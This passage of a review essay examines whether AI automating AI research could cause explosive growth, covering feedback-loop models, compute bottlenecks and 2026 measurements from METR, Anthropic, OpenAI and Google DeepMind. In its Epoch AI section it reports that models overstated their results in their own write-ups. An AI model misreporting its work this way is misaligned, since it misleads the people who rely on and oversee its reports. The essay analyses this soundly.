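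The loops also strengthen each other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes further software progress 0.7% faster, and chip technology has the same effect on itself. Each would fizzle out alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either also makes progress in the other 0.4% faster. When both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, so both accelerate.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general condition for explosive growth with any number of connected fields. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

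The test that Cunningham and colleagues describe uses a matrix, a table of numbers showing how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, is above 1. In the example with software and chips, it is 1.1. When Davidson and colleagues simulated full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other fields, their model reached a singularity within six years.

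*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies similar mathematics to a group of companies. If improvements spread between them, through published papers or staff who change jobs, the group can pass the threshold even when self-improvement would fizzle out at each company alone. Estimates of r for a single company could therefore understate the chance of acceleration across the industry.

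### Why growth probably wouldn't be singular

The models above treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next. When the speed of improvement depends on a fixed power of A, as in the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that this is an artefact of the equations. AI companies improve their systems in steps, and each step takes time.

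Suppose each AI system's score on some scale is the square of its predecessor's, so that successive systems score 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If every generation takes six months, the score grows much faster than exponentially. But it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any minimum generation time, however short.

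Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions for singular growth, both of which must hold. First, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Second, A must grow without bound.

Generation times that approach zero aren't enough for a singularity. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A rises enormously with each step. Solomonoff's toy model satisfies both conditions, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

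Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month, so growth becomes exponential. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has risen 64-fold in this one. After five years it has risen about 260,000-fold.

A minimum of this kind is very likely in practice. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for improving a model's main training, to seconds for redesigning the software around it. The very short loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity as the default. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a compatible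 result in a different model, where extra research effort can't make self-amplification arbitrarily fast unless the development cycle also gets shorter.

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, AI progress is exponential at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't shrink further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, AI approaches one of its ceilings and progress levels off. The standard model might describe the second phase quite well but be wrong about the later phases.

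### What early measurements can show

Measurements of AI progress can't establish that growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how AI improves at every future level of capability. Suppose capabilities grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, this looks like the start of singular growth, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capabilities never become infinite. A feedback loop that is too weak for singular growth today could also become stronger later.

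Acceleration might not last even if researchers have measured it correctly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could cause temporary bursts of growth. If AI makes only part of the training process more efficient, the rest becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half the maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

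The problem is worse near the threshold, where a small error in r can change the predicted outcome. In the worked example, r values of 0.8 and 1.2 led to completely different long-run outcomes, and Tadepalli's range for the efficiency ratio is several times as wide as the gap between them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that self-amplification can begin before it shows in the pace of progress.

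Ord still thinks an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against it. Evidence about how the elasticity changes over time, and how far companies can shorten a generation, would also help. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

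## Compute, data and human labour as limits on AI research

People who work on AI can seldom tell whether an idea is good until they have trained a model with it, and that takes compute. If a company's chips allow only so many experiments a month, a million extra automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the main objection economists raise to an explosion driven by software alone. The standard model leaves out this limit. It treats research as thinking, so more researchers always means faster progress.

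### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, like gas and electric heating. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 2, a company minimising its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher, and if σ is 0.5, it will use 0.5% more. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

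A simple formula for research effort, with compute for experiments K and labour L counting equally, is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, compute stays at 1 while labour rises from 1.

| σ | Effort with 2 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
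| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could only double the pace.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, that the returns ratio exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

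In the middle case, where σ is 1, the returns ratio has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which makes an intelligence explosion harder to achieve. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at about two-thirds, leaving about one-third for labour. Their central estimate of 1.89 for language models therefore becomes 0.63, and their other central estimates also fall below 1.

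### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies. Their data covered OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had fewer than thirty observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices, while allowing for lasting differences between companies. Over the period they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

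They estimated σ in two ways, with opposite results. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means labour could replace compute quite easily. When they instead counted frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

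The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. They bought many more units as the price per unit fell, which suggests that they were substituting compute for labour. But the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and spending a larger share on experiments despite this suggests that companies can't do without them.

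Whitfill and Wu have good reasons to regard the question as open. The raw-compute version uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. The sample is also very small, and wages and compute use may both have responded to something else, such as researchers becoming more productive.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company and year. The estimates would be the same for any fraction, as long as it never changed. But a constant fraction also implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade, and Whitfill and Wu accept that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

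The raw-compute estimate is also less stable than the study suggests. Its checks are described as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. The study seems to me too fragile to change anyone's view much in either direction.

### Working around scarce compute

Economists have estimated σ for other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which in the formula above would cap AI progress at five or six times its present speed. Davidson (2025) doubts in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that such figures apply to AI, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The figures also measure the effect of hiring more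 workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times the present speed is implausible, because a company with abundant AI labour could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, stop unpromising ones early, choose and design experiments better, and optimise all of its code. Better algorithms would also help. Forethought points out that they have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for training runs. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. That doesn't help if only frontier experiments count, since the frontier moves up by the same factor.

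There is some direct evidence that small experiments are enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each innovation took to develop. Researchers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But this count treats all innovations as equal, and the other half could include the most valuable ones. The compute required for innovations that used significant resources also doubled each year.

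How far thinking can replace testing depends on how predictable the results are. The draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares the possible ideas to a landscape. If the height at each point is random, knowing one height doesn't help predict another, and the only way to find a peak is to test more points. If the landscape has some hidden structure, a clever researcher can work out where to look. AI research has some structure, since a model's performance often improves predictably with compute, but many results still surprise people.

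Davidson's best guess is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, lies between about 0.83 and 1. A hundredfold rise in labour makes research 6 times faster if σ is 0.83 and 10 times faster if it is 1. For a 100,000-fold rise, the figures are 20 and 316. At the lower value, scarce compute would therefore slow research most late in an explosion. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

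Davidson argues that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. But this argument depends on measurements of algorithmic progress, which may be misleading.

### Gains that appear only at scale

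An influential estimate is that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the period's best-known improvements. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold each, and together they raised it less than tenfold.

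The exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more text, which also matters more at scale, contributed another factor of 3.7.

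Altogether they can account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly twelve doublings, and these two changes supply about ten of those. At the smallest scales, the total gain might be only about twentyfold. On this account, much of what looked like steady discovery was two discoveries becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. That weakens Davidson's historical argument, because progress could have looked strong even if research had slowed.

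The measured rate of progress also depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient mixture-of-experts design. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

If future gains are like this, holding compute fixed would largely stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms add nothing unless training compute also increases.

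But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs. If their compute stopped growing, or if they told an AI to improve itself on fixed hardware, the search might shift towards such methods, as it already has to some extent in universities. Economists call this directed technical change. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found. University researchers have always had small budgets, and the modest gains at small scale are weak evidence that there aren't many.

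Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that dependence on scale could make an explosion either less or more likely. Such dependence lowers the estimate of past progress on fixed compute. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at one fairly small size, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7, mostly because of the Transformer. On the other hand, each increase in compute may reveal algorithms that nobody could have noticed before, so an explosion that started after years of growth in compute might have many left to find.

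The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in the extrapolation. The experiments also leave out all developments since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, but finds no conclusive evidence.

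### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. For example, Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but gets far better results, which Millidge attributes mostly to its data. AI companies pay experts to write questions, sample answers and worked reasoning for the skills they want their models to learn. If each new skill needs its own collection of examples, an AI that is superb at inventing algorithms could still have to wait for the data.

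Millidge offered this as an impression from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small-scale experiment of this kind with public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. The two gains overlap, so the combined improvement is smaller than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. Patel and Han's annual figure for both together compounds to about 15 times over the six years.

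Their comparison probably overstates the importance of data at the largest companies. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, whereas large ones can learn from almost anything useful, and many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable. Still, most newer datasets are better selections from the same web pages, and selection can't keep improving indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can extend the supply.

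Data might be a weaker limit than this suggests, because AI can help improve and produce it. An automated researcher could try thousands of ways to filter a dataset and keep the ones that help. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering would probably give a one-time gain, but that AI could also help produce the practice tasks used in later training.

### Human judgment and low-hanging fruit

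The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks that researchers must do one after another, and AI does 80% of them 100 times faster than people. The project then goes 4.8 times faster. If the AI were 1,000 times faster than people, the project would still go only about 5 times faster, but if it did 95% of the tasks 100 times faster, the project would go about 17 times faster. If people still have to choose the research direction or decide when to abandon an approach, the time this takes them matters more than how fast the AI writes code.

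AI can also find improvements by itself and still not replace the people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can only reach the lower branches, while people can reach them all. The share of apples left is:

apples left = h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−a)

Here h is the share within the AI's reach, e is about 2.718, a is people's effort and b is the AI's effort, each adjusted for picking speed. If h is 0.4 and people have done nothing yet, an AI effort of 3 leaves 62% of the apples, and doubling that effort leaves 60%. But a human effort of 1 always removes 63% of the remaining apples.

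Each new AI model would therefore bring a jump in progress, after which improvement would return to the pace set by people. This differs from the standard model, where better AI raises the pace permanently. It also means that if an agent does a week's worth of human research, running it twice won't produce two weeks' worth.

The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected up to early 2026 fits this picture. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two typical AI contributions cut it by about 1% each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try roughly 700 changes to a similar program over two days. It found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, but none was groundbreaking.

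Cunningham and Shetty's model doesn't rule out an explosion, because the improvements AI finds can make the next AI more capable. For an explosion to happen, each doubling of the length of task an AI can handle must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain, and on whether AI's abilities grow faster than the supply of improvements runs out. Those abilities can grow quickly. Their note quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at solving the easiest open problems, and within months AI had produced the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

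### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data, and propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each discovers. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's study, which is that companies chose their own mix of researchers and chips for reasons outsiders can't see. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well. As a cheap alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

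The managers' answers would be interesting but probably not decisive. In the table at the start of this section, doubling labour raises research effort by 33%, 41% or 46%, depending on σ, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundredfold increase separates the cases clearly, because it multiplies research effort by about 2, 10 or 30. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to save money.

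A good test of whether compute limits AI research would give some teams many more agents, others much more compute for experiments, and others both. If extra agents achieved little alone but a great deal with extra compute, compute would be the limit. If they achieved little either way, the more likely explanation would be that the agents had run out of improvements they could find. We can't tell which explanation is right just by observing faster research at a company whose compute is also growing. Whoever ran the test would also have to retest the best discoveries in much larger training runs to see whether the gains last, and few organisations could afford that.

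## What measurements inside AI companies show

Until someone runs that kind of test, the best evidence comes from AI companies' own records, several of which became public in the autumn of 2026. There is strong evidence that AI helps with AI research, and fairly good evidence that AI progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has yet shown that the speed-up could sustain itself without more chips or people.

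### How much AI helps

Cunningham and colleagues collect several signs that AI helps the people who build it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI is short of compute, so it probably wouldn't have made this change if the tools didn't help.

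Estimating how much AI helps is much harder. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the figure for AI at 1.4 to 2 times. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which would make them busier without bringing the next model much closer.

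A direct test by Epoch AI had less favorable results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. One task can't represent all of AI research, but the result is consistent with the view that AI speeds up researchers without yet replacing them.

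### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative of the new records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

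METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

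The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

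Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and argues that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, could still explain the data from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data quite well. So part of the 1.9 could be a one-time gain.

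Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

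### What caused the speed-up

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But it thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

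Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says that more than half of the evidence it found most informative was redacted. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers go faster, is sensible, but the redactions leave the public with the least persuasive part of the case. Even the people who saw everything found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

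The best alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company was late to benefit from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which trains a model to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability sped up by a factor of two to three when reasoning models arrived in 2024. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a blogger's thread begun in 2024) pointed out that the 2024 speed-up had come from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's rate of progress stayed the same until late 2025 and then also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, which makes it harder to justify crediting AI assistance for one speed-up and a new training method for the other.

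This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond the first reasoning models. Continued fast progress at Anthropic therefore doesn't require help from AI either. METR partly agrees about how the acceleration began, so the dispute is mainly over what has kept it going. METR's reasons for its view on that are redacted. AI probably contributed a good deal, given how much of the work it now does, but the public evidence doesn't justify much confidence in the 80% figure.

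Epoch AI also compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Across the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted later results best. This suggests a single shift to a faster pace rather than continuing acceleration, although several accelerating curves did almost as well. The three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had less data.

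### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

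*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

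The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with a large stock of unused compute. On this account, both the slow period and the fast one were abnormal. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took about four years, an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year, so the new rate is only about three times that average. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but anyone arguing that AI caused the change should first rule it out.

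Loss also misses a lot of progress. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer shares the company's own loss curve but notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

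Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but its scores on the ECI and another capabilities index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Until someone explains the mismatch, readers shouldn't assume that a sevenfold change in loss means an equally large change in anything people care about.

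Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to disagree in an interview that The News International covered in late November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

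The two statements can both be true, though. Ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI's help. AI could therefore be a major cause of recent gains even if the overall pace stayed the same. Or the pace may have changed between October and November. Either way, Google DeepMind's report shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without getting the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

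### The 15% threshold

None of these measurements held compute fixed, so none directly tests whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues made an indirect test, in September, from the standard model. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one ECI point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

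- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this number is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** An increase of 1% in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. In the units of the formula, this number is 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and nobody has measured it well.

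The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One more index point takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort. If gaining that point adds at least that much effort, the increase is enough to gain the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised research productivity since February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that month. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

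However, 9% is an average over more than a year, while the threshold applies to the gain from the next point. If productivity had doubled over just the last four of the 16 points, each of those four would have added about 19%, enough to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. If everything else stays the same, Naam's conclusion implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point, so 16 points would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times.

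Two inputs, AI's actual contribution to research and the return to research, can produce a gap of this size. Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, in which case the return to research would be lower. The table shows how the test result changes with other plausible values. The estimates of efficiency growth come from Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the literature, and the last column uses unrounded figures.

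| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point achieved | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' inputs | 15% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | already strong enough |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as estimated for small models | 42% | 9% | 4.8 |
| AI quadruples labour, which only doubles research effort because compute matters equally | 15% | 4% | 3.6 |
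| Both of the last two | 42% | 4% | 9.6 |

Published estimates therefore vary enough to support either Naam's view or the view that the loop has already passed the threshold. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in the data available in September. METR's figures from Anthropic's internal models have since weakened that part of his argument, but they don't settle the value of either input.

### What a doubling implies

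Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's report, arguing that if capabilities progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. The growth of training runs has not accelerated, so algorithms must account for all of the speed-up. If algorithms used to supply half of progress, they must now advance three times as fast to double the overall rate, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the doubling and uses a range of 2 to 3 for this factor.

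Researchers' labour is also only one of the inputs to better algorithms. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, then making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour has increased about tenfold, as if each researcher could fit ten working days into one. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelvefold.

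If each improvement in AI then speeds up research further, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Each step in the calculation depends heavily on the one before. If the true speed-up is 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, and algorithms supply half of progress, then algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to be only about 3 times as productive. If late gains from reinforcement learning explain some of that 1.4, the productivity estimate falls further. Agreement with staff estimates also adds only limited support, because METR itself has found such surveys unreliable.

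Cotra's figure of 10 doesn't pass Cunningham and colleagues' test either. If labour and compute are equally important, ten times the labour produces about 3.2 times the research effort. dprkay puts the recent trend in AECI at 29 points a year. If all of the increase in effort came in that year, and the two indexes have similar scales, each point brought about 4% more effort, well below the 15% the test requires. This is another average, so the latest points may have brought more. Still, AI could have made researchers ten times as productive without the process being able to sustain itself.

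Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two issues. The report persuaded Davidson strongly that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages and considers what the report adds to each:

| Stage | Davidson's view after the report | Main remaining doubt |
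|---|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than expected | How much of the speed-up AI caused |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger than expected | Shortages of compute may start to matter later |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger than expected | Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning |

The second stage matters most for the economists' objection about compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research. If Anthropic's algorithms are advancing 2.5 to 3 times as fast without faster growth in compute, that example is wrong. Davidson therefore thinks the report rules out the strongest versions of the objection. Milder versions, in which compute becomes the limit after a larger rise in labour, remain plausible,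 and new algorithms may keep appearing only because training runs keep growing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment.

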